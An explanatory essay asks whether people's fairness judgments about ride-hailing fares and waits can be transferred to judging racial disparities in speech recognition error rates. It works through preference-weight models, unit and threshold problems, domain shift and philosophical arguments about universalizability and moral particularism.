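# Transferring moral judgments from one domain to another: from ride-hailing to speech recognition

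## Ride-hailing, speech recognition and the question of transfer

Transferring a moral judgment means using people's verdict about one kind of application to reach a verdict about another. The idea comes up when designers want a system to respect what people think is fair, but have evidence only about some other system. Suppose a few thousand people have said which ways of pricing a ride through an app they find fair or unfair. The question is whether a company that makes speech recognition software, which turns spoken words into text, may use those answers to decide how much worse its product can acceptably work for some speakers than for others.

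A moral judgment is a verdict that an action, policy or system is right or wrong, fair or unfair, acceptable or unacceptable. Elicitation means collecting such judgments by asking people to rate cases, choose between them or explain them. From enough answers, a researcher can build a moral model, which is a rule or trained system that takes a description of a case and predicts how people would judge it. A domain is a kind of application with its own purpose, affected people and institutions. Transfer means applying judgments that people gave in one domain (the source), or a model of those judgments, to another domain (the target).

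Here, ride-hailing is the source domain and speech recognition is the target. Researchers have measured a moral problem in each, and the two problems look similar on the surface.

### Fares and waits

A ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft connects passengers with drivers through an app. Taxis usually charge a fixed, public rate, but ride-hailing fares vary. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) describes how they depend on distance, time, and current supply and demand. When requests in one part of a city exceed the number of available drivers, the software multiplies the price, which Uber calls surge pricing. Two people can pay different fares for equally long trips because one of them lives where drivers are scarce.

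Waiting times depend on the dispatch system, the software that decides which nearby driver gets which order. In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) compared average waits across 491 regions of the Chinese city of Shenzhen and found large differences, for instance between the business district and the suburbs. They had earlier studied what people think is fair in ride-hailing and found that passengers wanted equal waits, particularly among those close to each other at the same time.

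Jiang and colleagues turned this into a rule for a dispatch system. Two passengers in the same region and the same hour should wait equally long. Waits can differ between regions, and the fair wait in a region grows with the ratio of passengers to drivers who prefer to work there. This comes close to a moral model in the sense above, and it includes a moral decision that the passengers may never have made, namely that a longer wait is fair in a neighbourhood drivers avoid.

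Such avoidance may also explain the unequal fares found in the first large study to measure them. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) used records of 100.7 million trips between November 2018 and September 2019, which Chicago had required the companies to publish. Removing shared rides and incomplete rows left about 68 million trips, each with a fare, a duration, and the census tracts where it began and ended. A census tract is roughly a neighbourhood, with 1,200 to 8,000 residents. Because the records had no information about the riders, Pandey and Caliskan matched the tracts to survey data on their residents.

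They then calculated the average fare per mile for each tract and split the tracts into two groups by their share of non-white residents, for example at 50 per cent. The effect size at that split is the mean fare below it minus the mean fare above it, divided by the standard deviation of fares. They moved the split from the lowest share of non-white residents to the highest and combined the effect sizes in a weighted average, so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary split. They did the same for poverty, age, education and other attributes.

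Trips that ended in tracts with more non-white residents cost more per mile, by a combined 0.32 standard deviations. Trips to poorer tracts also cost more, by 0.28. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so these differences are modest. Pandey and Caliskan found no significant association with either attribute for Chicago taxis over the same months. The largest demographic gap in the ride-hailing data was by age. Rides cost more where residents were younger, by 0.69 standard deviations, and Pandey and Caliskan thought that higher demand and longer trip times might explain this.

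Demand does not explain the racial gap. Trips to the less white neighbourhoods took longer per mile, which raises a fare, but fewer people there ordered rides, which ought to lower it. One explanation Pandey and Caliskan offer is that drivers avoid these neighbourhoods, so that even a few requests exceed the supply. They cite an earlier experiment by Ge and colleagues, in which drivers in Boston cancelled on riders with African-American names more than twice as often as on others, and riders with such names in Seattle waited almost 35 per cent longer. Pandey and Caliskan could not test the explanation for Chicago, because the companies do not publish ride requests or how they route drivers. Their study compared neighbourhoods and did not show that anyone charged a Black rider more than a white rider for the same trip.

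Those trips are now seven years old, and no one seems to have repeated the analysis on 2025 or 2026 fares. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) also covers Chicago, but it looks at drivers. The Shenzhen waiting times are more recent, but they are broken down by region of the city, not by ethnic group. The racial fare gap is therefore a finding about 2018 and 2019, and it may have closed or grown since.

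### Misheard words

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with one made by a careful human:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with wrong ones, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number the person spoke. If somebody says "please take me to the station" and the machine returns "please take me the nation", it has dropped one word and replaced another, making two errors in six words, or 33 per cent.

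Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, measured the word error rates of commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recordings of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, cut into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds. They matched the snippets across the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 for each group. The average error rate across the five systems was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Every system had a higher error rate for Black speakers. The rates were 27 and 15 per cent for Microsoft's system, the most accurate, and 45 and 23 per cent for Apple's, the least accurate.

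The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with an error rate above 50 per cent is useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23 per cent of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'.

Recognisers of that generation generally had two parts that might be at fault, an acoustic model that matches sounds to words and a language model that estimates which word is likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues found little sign that the language models handled Black speakers' words or grammar badly. The systems' vocabularies included at least 98 per cent of the words each group spoke. The companies do not publish their language models, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' sentences better, on average, than the white speakers'.

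The researchers then searched the recordings for phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said, word for word, such as "and my mother was a". They found 206, each five to eight words long. Error rates on these phrases were still about twice as high for Black speakers, at 13 per cent against 7 with Microsoft's system and 28 against 12 with Apple's. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from how the acoustic models handled pronunciation, rhythm and pitch. The researchers thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers, and *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) also attributes the disparity mainly to unbalanced training data.

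All the white speakers in the study lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so part of the gap could be regional. But errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a snippet. In Rochester, New York, where the Black interviewees used few such features, error rates were about as low as in California, though the study included only 13 speakers from that city.

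*Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Choi and Choi, 2025) argues that a high error rate is a form of disrespect as well as a technical defect when it falls persistently on the same dialects, because it signals that some voices are less worth understanding. Errors also take up speakers' time. If each one takes 10 to 15 seconds to notice and repair, a five-minute call to customer service could grow by two or three minutes for a speaker of African American Vernacular English, though this is the paper's rough estimate and not a measurement. Errors can also do harm when other people read the transcript. An employer who reads a garbled transcript of a job interview may turn the applicant down without forming any view of the applicant's accent.

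The speech recognisers of 2020 are obsolete, but newer ones still show the gap. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, on recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for white speakers.

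Whether that is progress depends on whether the groups' error rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The difference was 16 percentage points in the 2020 study and is under 6 here, but the ratio has risen from about 1.8 to 3. (The comparison is loose, since people reading a sentence aloud are easier to transcribe than people talking in an interview.) Another of the nine systems, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, had nearly equal error rates for the two groups, 10.2 and 9.4 per cent, yet both groups got worse transcripts from it than from the unequal Qwen system. A designer who has promised "fair" speech recognition would have to decide whether the promise was about the difference, the ratio or each group's own error rate.

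Recent evidence on commercial systems is more limited. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 20 per cent for African American speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers with systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. All the speakers came from the Pacific Northwest, so regional differences can't explain the gap, as they might in the 2020 result. But the measurements date from 2022 and cover only four speakers per group, reading word lists, and IBM's system performed equally well for both groups.

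Newer systems do not reliably serve accented speakers better either. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, most of them recordings of people who speak English as a second language. The gap between a standard accent and the worst-served accent shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight. Part of the reason may be that developers rarely check for such gaps, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports considered accent diversity. These results don't cover African American English, but they count against the hope that larger models will close such gaps on their own.

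### Why anyone would reuse the answers

Ride-hailing and speech recognition seem to call for the same moral judgment. In both cases, software gives one group a worse deal than another without anyone having to intend it, and the people who lose out can do little about it. Residents do not control how many drivers come to their neighbourhood, and speakers cannot easily change their accent. Researchers also describe both problems by comparing averages between groups. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), equal performance across groups has been the most common meaning of fairness in its field since the mid-2010s. Someone who already knew from thousands of answers that people object to more expensive rides in Black neighbourhoods might understandably assume that people would judge unequal speech recognition the same way.

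However, the Chicago gap is measured in money per mile and the speech gap in wrong words per hundred, and nobody has a way to convert one into the other. A person who doesn't mind a ride that costs 5 per cent more has expressed no view on five extra errors in every hundred words. Choi and Choi hold that speech also raises moral problems that other kinds of algorithmic unfairness do not, above all because the way people talk is closely tied to who they are. If they are right, a survey about fares leaves out the most important moral issue in speech recognition.

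The case for trying anyway is mostly that it saves time and money. Eliciting judgments properly means writing cases that respondents can follow, recruiting respondents (including some whom the system affects), paying them, and checking that they understood the questions. This work has to be repeated for each application, and speech recognition alone has many. Koenecke and colleagues mention virtual assistants, captions, medical dictation, hands-free computing and courtroom transcripts, and people might well want a stricter standard for a courtroom transcript than for a shopping list. By the time a careful study of one use is ready, the developer may have replaced the recogniser. A company that already holds a set of judgments about ride-hailing could get some answer from them the same day. If it is not allowed to use them, it may ask nobody about speech recognition and rely on what its engineers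 consider fair.

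## The parts of a learned moral judgment

A company that wants to apply people's judgments about ride-hailing to a speech recogniser has to decide which part of those judgments to transfer. Suppose people preferred a dispatch system with slightly longer waits overall to one that left some neighbourhoods waiting much longer than others. The company could transfer the verdict, and pick the more equal recogniser because people picked the more equal dispatch system. It could transfer only the list of relevant properties, here the average burden and the gap between groups, and leave open how much each counts. It could transfer the properties along with their weights, which express how much extra average burden people will accept to make the gap smaller. Or it could transfer a threshold, such as a rule that no group may wait more than three minutes longer than another.

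In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) divided a judgment into parts in roughly this way. They surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Respondents judged whether a program advising on bail could fairly use ten kinds of information, including current charges, school behaviour and the criminal records of friends. They also rated the information on eight properties, such as relevance, reliability, privacy and whether the defendant had any choice about it. A single simple classifier, given a person's ratings, correctly predicted whether that person would call the information fair to use more than 85 per cent of the time.

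People often disagreed about the verdict, mostly because they disagreed about the properties. For example, one person might think that having criminal friends leads to crime and another might not. People who rated the properties similarly tended to reach similar verdicts. This gives some reason to hope that the weights will transfer to a new domain, but someone still has to find out which properties the new case has, and answers about ride-hailing don't include that information.

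The list of properties may also suit one question but not another. Two of the eight properties made no statistically significant difference to the predictions, and both concerned groups: whether using the information would produce unequal outcomes, and whether belonging to a sensitive group had caused it. A speech company that borrowed this model would get no reliable weight for the gap between Black and white speakers, which is what it wants to judge.

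### From choices to weights

People find it hard to put a number on how bad something is, but they can usually tell which of two options is worse, so researchers tend to collect pairwise choices. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and to choose between policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to Covid patients. Each description listed the years of life the policy would save, the share of patients who would survive, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in six age groups.

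To get from such choices to weights, researchers assume that every option has a hidden score and that people tend to choose the option with the higher one. The score is a weighted sum of the option's features:

s(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + wₙxₙ(A)

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

A and B are the two options, and s(A) and s(B) are their scores. x₁(A) to xₙ(A) are the n features of A, such as its average wait, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of those features. A weight is negative if the feature makes an option worse. P(A over B) is the chance that a respondent picks A when the alternative is B, and e is the constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it leads by three, 95 per cent. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

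The second formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is now used in much of the training of chatbots on human ratings. *From Weights to Words* (2026) applies it to moral dilemmas. A language model produces the features by turning each description into a row of numbers, so there is no human-written list of properties to check against a new domain. The paper's method puts what the model has learned into words that people can read and edit.

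Even a handwritten list reflects the researchers' decisions as well as the respondents' concerns. Johnston and colleagues fitted a model that included two measures of inequality between age groups. They never showed these measures to respondents because they thought the figures were too hard to interpret.

The size of a single weight has little moral meaning, since people who answer erratically produce smaller weights overall. The ratio of two weights is more informative. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses this ratio to find how much one outcome of running an emergency department should count relative to another. Its respondents were language models, which can favour an option because of its position in the question, so the fitted formula includes a term for presentation order. People sometimes contradict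 themselves too, and Johnston and colleagues treat those contradictions as noise around a stable set of weights.

The model also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another multiply. If 75 per cent of people choose A over B and 75 per cent choose B over C, the odds are three to one in each case, so the model predicts odds of nine to one, or 90 per cent, for A over C. If only 60 per cent choose A over C, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that real comparisons may not have the structure the model requires, so fitting a set of weights does not prove that people made their choices by weighing factors.

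Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, gives a philosophical argument for combining measures of accuracy and fairness into a weighted sum, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if someone has coherent preferences between uncertain prospects, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good by every separate measure of accuracy and fairness, then the person's overall preference must be a weighted sum of the values placed on those measures. Those values need not rise in proportion to the measures, since someone may care little about further improvements once a system is fair enough. The theorem doesn't set the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral argument, so the argument supports using a weighted sum in both ride-hailing and speech recognition but doesn't show that the weights should be the same.

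Pairwise choices also don't show where a respondent's threshold of acceptability lies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) states the usual assumption that a choice depends only on the difference between the two options' features. Under this assumption, adding 100 points to every score changes none of the predicted choices. The scores have no natural zero, so *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (2024) sets one by requiring them to sum to zero. A respondent who picks the better of two dispatch systems may find both acceptable or both unacceptable, so researchers have to ask about the threshold directly.

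### Minutes of waiting and wrong words

A small invented example shows which parts survive a move from rides to speech. Let the badness of a system be

badness = average burden + b × gap between groups

where b is the weight of the gap relative to the average. This is the scoring formula with the sign reversed, so a lower number is better. A ride-hailing company can choose between dispatch systems X and Y, and a speech company between recognisers X′ and Y′. Burdens are in minutes of waiting for the first pair and in percentage points of word error rate for the second.

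| Option | Average burden | Gap | Badness if b = 0.5 | Badness if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (rides) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Y (rides) | 7 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.25 |
| X′ (speech) | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Y′ (speech) | 12 | 2 | 13 | 12.5 |

If the ride-hailing survey gives b = 0.5, Y is better than X because its score is lower (7.5 versus 8). With the same b, Y′ is better than X′ for the speech company (13 versus 14). Nobody has to decide how many wrong words equal a minute of waiting, because the formula is never used to compare a ride with a transcript. The company can also write its errors as percentage points or as fractions without changing which option is better. With fractions, the scores for Y′ and X′ become 0.13 and 0.14, and their order stays the same because any change of unit multiplies both scores by the same number.

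This works only if the average and the gap are in the same unit. If the gap is a ratio, changing the unit of the average can change which option scores better. For example, suppose two groups of equal size wait 8 and 4 minutes under X, a ratio of 2, and 7.5 and 6.5 minutes under Y, a ratio of about 1.15. With b still at 0.5, X scores 7 and Y about 7.6, so X is better. With the averages in hours, X scores 1.1 and Y about 0.7, so Y is better. A company that measures its gaps as ratios, as some researchers do for speech recognisers, can't reuse a weight without also checking the units.

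The predicted strength of people's preference is less robust than the ranking because it depends on the units used for errors. If one point of badness is one point of score, the model predicts that 62 per cent of people would choose Y over X and 73 per cent would choose Y′ over X′. Writing the same errors as fractions lowers the second figure to 50.2 per cent, almost an even split. A claim that "most people would prefer Y′" therefore does not carry over, although the order of the options does.

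A threshold is even harder to transfer because it depends on the unit of measurement. The rule "no gap above 3" forbids X and allows Y when waits are measured in minutes, but it forbids both when they are measured in seconds, since the gaps are then 240 and 60. For speech, the rule forbids X′ if errors are measured in percentage points but forbids nothing if they are measured as fractions, since the gaps are then 0.08 and 0.02. The speech company has to decide what difference in misheard words corresponds to a three-minute difference in waiting, and it can't work this out from the ride-hailing answers.

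A threshold can avoid the problem of units if it is a proportion, such as "no gap larger than half the average burden". That rule forbids X and X′ and allows Y and Y′ in any unit. It is still doubtful, because of the recognisers that Ginjala and colleagues tested, it would forbid Qwen and allow Whisper, although Black speakers get worse transcripts from Whisper than from Qwen. People might accept that result, but finding out would require asking them about transcripts.

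The weight is the other weak point. Suppose people care less about the gap in speech recognition than in ride-hailing, and b falls to 0.25. X′ then scores 12 and Y′ 12.5, so the less equal recogniser becomes the better one. To find where the ranking turns, set the two scores equal:

10 + 8b = 12 + 2b, so b = 1/3

Y′ is better if b is above one third, and X′ is better if b is below it. The break-even for the rides happens to be the same, since 6 + 4b = 7 + b also gives one third. If the company knows only that people preferred Y to X, it can infer only that b exceeds one third for rides. The value could be 0.34 or 5, so the company can't tell from a single choice whether someone barely minds the gap or minds it more than anything else.

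Even when the weight stays the same, the verdict may change. Suppose one recogniser has an average error rate of 10 per cent and a gap of 6 points, and another has an average of 13 per cent and a gap of 2. At b = 0.5 they score 13 and 14, so the less equal recogniser is better by the same standard that favoured the more equal dispatch system. A company that carried over the verdict "choose the more equal system" would misapply its customers' values.

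Researchers already use formulas of this form for real decisions. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) considers how a public defender's office in California might give clients free rides to court. The paper simulates a policy that spends money wherever a dollar does most to get people to their hearings. With a budget of about $80,000, the policy spent an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live further from the courthouse and their rides cost more. The paper proposes an alternative that maximises the benefit of the rides minus a penalty for unequal spending. A constant, λ, sets the size of the penalty and corresponds to b.

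They suggest finding λ by showing policymakers comparisons "from a specific problem domain" and choosing the value that best fits their preferences in that domain. They also polled 136 Americans on a version with Black and white residents. Most would give up some court appearances to provide more rides for Black clients, but how many varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans. A single b for "what people think" averages over these differences even before anyone applies it to another domain.

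### New cases and new verdicts

A model can do badly in a new domain for two reasons. The domain may contain different cases, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift (covariates are the features that describe a case). Or the right verdict on a case may have changed although its description has not, which they call concept shift.

Suppose the ride-hailing survey included only gaps of up to five minutes. Koenecke and colleagues found a gap of 16 percentage points between Black and white speakers. A model fitted to the survey has to extend its straight line far beyond the data, and it may go wrong because people object to large gaps more than proportionally. This would be covariate shift, since the same people would have judged large gaps in waiting just as severely, and a survey with more extreme rides could have revealed this. If b is 0.5 for waits and 0.25 for words, the problem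 is concept shift, and only judgments about speech can correct it.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, give a real example of weights changing. They asked people which of three imaginary medical algorithms was morally preferable. The first was right for 99 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women (94 per cent overall), the second for 92 and 90 per cent (91 per cent overall), and the third for 86 per cent of both. People gave accuracy more weight, and equality less, when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. Similarly, they gave accuracy more weight for jail time than for the amount of bail.

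In the terms of the worked example, the three algorithms have average errors of 6, 9 and 14 points and gaps of 10, 2 and 0. Someone who follows the badness formula will choose the first if b is below 0.375 and the third only if b is above 2.5. The third serves women worse than even the most unequal algorithm does, so rejecting it shows little about how much someone minds a gap. The choice between the first two is more informative. The evidence on stakes is also mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such studies, cites interviews by Koene and colleagues in which participants put ethical considerations above higher accuracy.

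Whether a difference counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on how much the description of each case includes. If it gives only accuracy and gap, skin cancer and flu are the same case with different verdicts. Adding the seriousness of a mistake makes them different cases, which one model might handle. But the model can learn how much weight to give seriousness only from data in which seriousness varies. If every mistake in the ride-hailing survey makes somebody wait a few minutes at the kerb, adding this property won't help the model judge a speech company that sells courtroom transcripts.

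### Measuring what is lost

The usual test of transfer is to fit a model in one domain and see how well it predicts people's judgments in another. Albach (2021) did this in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, with 2,157 people and six domains: bail, child protective services, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. Each respondent judged whether an algorithm in one domain could fairly use certain information, and rated the information on properties taken from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

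Albach used four accuracy figures to interpret the result. For accuracy within a domain, she split the domain's answers randomly in half, fitted a predictor to one half, tested it on the other, and averaged the results over 1,000 such splits. To measure how useful a domain is as a source, she fitted a predictor in that domain and tested it in the other five. To measure how easy a domain is as a target, she fitted predictors in the other five and tested them in that domain. The fourth figure is the accuracy of a predictor that always gives the more common answer, "fair" or "unfair".

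The accuracy of a model built for the new domain is a realistic ceiling, because even that model will not predict everyone's judgments. The floor is the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. Albach reports accuracies of around 80 per cent across domains, which would be impressive against a floor of 50 per cent but close to worthless against one of 79. Suppose a model scores 85 per cent in its original domain and 80 per cent in a new one, where always guessing the more common answer scores 78 per cent. If a model built for the new domain would also score 85 per cent there, the transferred model has kept 2 of the 7 percentage points that a model can add to guessing. For pairwise choices the floor is usually near 50 per cent, though *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* uses a more demanding one, the accuracy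 of a predictor that knows only the order in which the options appeared.

In Albach's test, only the way people get from properties to a verdict carried over to the new domain. The predictor's inputs there were ratings that respondents gave in that domain, so a speech company could not run it on ride-hailing data alone and would still have to ask people about the properties.

### A model that rules on cancelled rides

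RideJudge is a recent system that judges disputes over cancelled ride-hailing orders, and does it well. Wu, Zhen and colleagues built it with the Chinese company DiDi and describe it in *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication* (2026). After an abnormal cancellation, the platform has to decide whether the driver was at fault and how seriously. RideJudge receives the order record, including details such as how long the car stood still, and a map of the driver's actual route drawn over the planned one. Other software selects the platform rules that may apply and summarises four similar past cases. RideJudge then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict on an ordered scale of liability.

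Its larger version agreed with human reviewers on 88.4 per cent of 2,709 difficult cases. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general language model that saw the text but not the map, managed about 75 per cent overall but did slightly better on orders that drivers had cancelled, with 86 per cent against 84. These scores need a baseline, because a small general model that found fewer than one in ten of the drivers at fault was still right 71 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues do not report how often always giving the most common verdict would have been correct. They also did not ask passengers or drivers whether the verdicts were fair, so the 88.4 per cent measures agreement with reviewers who apply DiDi's rules.

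Within those rules, RideJudge transfers well between cities. It remained consistently accurate on 5,000 appeals from ten large Chinese cities, a mild covariate shift in which the streets and traffic differ but the meaning of a detour stays the same. But when Wu and colleagues removed the selected rules and past cases, accuracy on appealed orders fell from 92 to 71 per cent, so a good part of the system's skill depends on material specific to the platform.

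None of that material has a counterpart in speech recognition. In one kind of misconduct in the training data, a driver arrives at the pick-up point and leaves instead of waiting. The relevant properties are a place, an arrival and a departure, and the threshold is a distance on the map. A recogniser that transcribes "to the station" as "the nation" makes an error that involves none of these. Someone could describe the driver's offence more abstractly, as letting down a person who relies on you, and that description might also fit a bad transcript. But it would be a new rule, and somebody would have to work out what it requires of a speech company.

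Another difference is that RideJudge assigns blame for a single event, while the disparity in error rates between Black and white speakers appears only across many recordings. For the same reason, RideJudge could not have judged the fares in Chicago, even though they also come from ride-hailing.

Wu and colleagues also tested their approach on predicting how quickly animals on a Malaysian pet-adoption site find a home. It was right 60.2 per cent of the time, against about 34 per cent for general models, and they take this as evidence of strong transferability. But they transferred only the design. They trained the model on 10,000 adoption records, gave it a library of 3,000 past cases and compiled 48 new rules about pets. A speech company that adopted the design would still have to supply its own cases, rules and verdicts, which it had hoped to avoid.

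## The argument that like cases must be judged alike

RideJudge applied an existing method to a new application and needed new rules to do so. There is a serious philosophical argument that moral verdicts should carry over too. Someone who objects when rides to Black neighbourhoods cost more, but doesn't mind when Black speakers get worse transcripts, seems to owe an explanation. If the higher fares are wrong because people get a worse deal through no fault of their own, giving Black speakers worse transcripts should be wrong for the same reason.

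Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Two cases that share all their morally relevant features deserve the same verdict.
2. People's judgments about ride-hailing reveal which features are relevant and how they count.
3. Unequal speech recognition shares those features.
4. So the verdict on ride-hailing carries over to speech recognition.

The last claim follows from the others, so anyone who rejects it has to find a fault earlier on.

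### Universalizability and supervenience

Few philosophers would dispute the first claim, which rests on two widely accepted ideas. One is universalizability, the requirement that anyone who calls an act wrong must also call wrong any other act exactly like it in its general features. General features exclude the particular people and places involved, so a passenger who objects to a surcharge on her own street can't approve of an identical surcharge on the next street merely because she doesn't live there. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made universalizability central to his moral theory in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces the idea to Kant, who held that people should act only on policies they could will as a universal law.

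Supervenience is the claim that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If two dispatch systems match in fares, waits, passengers, contracts, history and every other non-moral respect, one can't be fair and the other unfair. This is a claim about the things being judged, whereas universalizability is a demand on the people who judge them. Philosophers who disagree deeply about the nature of moral properties usually accept supervenience.

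Neither idea is enough to settle how to judge a speech company, because no two real cases are exactly alike. Supervenience rules out a moral difference only where there is no other difference, and a fare differs from a transcript in many ways. A person who wants to excuse the speech company can point out that only ride-hailing involves a car. The excuse is weak, but it is consistent with both ideas. To dismiss it, a critic has to say that cars are irrelevant here, and neither idea determines which features are relevant.

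If supervenience holds, there is in principle a table that lists every possible situation, described in full, with the right verdict beside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both supporters and opponents of moral principles generally deny that such a table is a set of principles. Its entries would be full of irrelevant detail and wouldn't explain any verdict. The table wouldn't help the company either, because a ride-hailing survey would provide only a few of the entries about rides and none about speech.

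The word "relevant" in the first claim avoids the problem of exact likeness, but it also makes the claim uninformative. If a relevant feature is any feature that affects the verdict, then cases that share all their relevant features get the same verdict by definition. We still have to find out which features matter for ride-hailing, and whether they matter in the same way for speech recognition.

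### Reasons and the conditions they depend on

If a survey shows that people object to unequal waits, one might infer that an unequal burden always counts against a system, including a speech recogniser. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is a leading critic of this kind of inference. It assumes what he calls atomism, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason in every case, and always on the same side. He attributed atomism to Hare, though that reading of Hare is open to dispute. Dancy instead defends holism, the view that a feature that counts in favour in one case may count for nothing, or against, in another.

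In *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, Levine retells one of Dancy's cases, in which a person borrows something and then finds out that the lender had stolen it. Normally, having borrowed a thing from someone is a reason to return it to that person. Dancy thinks that in this case the borrowing gives no reason at all to return the thing to the thief, whereas an atomist would say that the reason is still there but the theft outweighs it.

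Dancy describes such cases by separating reasons from the conditions under which they are reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler, a condition that allows the humour to count. If the remark is also offensive, the offensiveness may be a disabler, so that the humour gives no reason to make the remark. A gloomy mood that needs lifting can intensify the reason, and other conditions can attenuate it, or weaken it without removing it.

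The enabler is not part of the reason. If a person tells a joke because it is funny, the audience's receptiveness is not part of their reason, even though the joke would be pointless without it. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, gives a case in which a consideration can also switch from counting against an act to counting for it. The fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but in a bluffing game it may count in favour.

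The same distinction applies to ride-hailing. A pricing system is open to objection because one group of passengers pays more, but the objection may be weaker because those passengers saw the fare and accepted it before the car came. A survey that records only how strongly people object to the higher fare measures the strength of that reason under the condition that passengers accepted the fare in advance.

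Verdicts on fares may still transfer. According to holism, any reason could count differently in some possible case, but some reasons may still count the same way in every case that actually comes up. Many philosophers also accept only part of holism. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a weak particularism on which some features vary in direction and others never do. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to an animal always counts against an action. If unequal burdens are like suffering, at least the direction in which inequality counts can be safely carried over from the ride-hailing judgments. Even that is in doubt if they are like funniness. People accept some unequal burdens without complaint, such as a longer journey for somebody who lives further away.

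Rebecca Stangl has defended another partial view, that virtues can count for or against an action depending on the case, while vices always count against it. On this view, a property such as "disrespectful" would count against an action in every domain. But somebody would still have to decide whether a recogniser that mishears Black speakers is disrespectful. Choi and Choi think it is, but a person who sees only a shortage of training data may disagree. Judging the recogniser is mostly a matter of settling that question, and nobody can settle it by consulting opinions about fares.

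### What a single contrast can show

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in that factor and nothing else. Researchers who change one feature of a survey question at a time rely on the same logic. The best-known philosophical example is from James Rachels, who asked in 1975 whether killing is worse in itself than letting someone die. In one case, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. In the other, Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones does nothing while he drowns. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He thought that when a killing does seem worse, something else about the case must explain it.

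Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the last step. Rachels assumed that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traced this to a deeper assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate amounts, one from each factor, so that each factor contributes the same amount regardless of the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two of Kagan's objections. Someone could describe another pair of cases that differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, but in which the killing seems far worse. By Rachels's method, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse in itself and that it isn't. Kagan also asked why the contributions should be added rather than, say, multiplied. Suppose the wrongness of a gap in waiting times is the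 size of the gap multiplied by a number that runs from 0, if passengers freely chose the slower service, to 1, if they had no choice. A survey about passengers who had chosen freely would correctly find that the gap made no difference in their case, but that finding couldn't be applied to passengers who had less choice.

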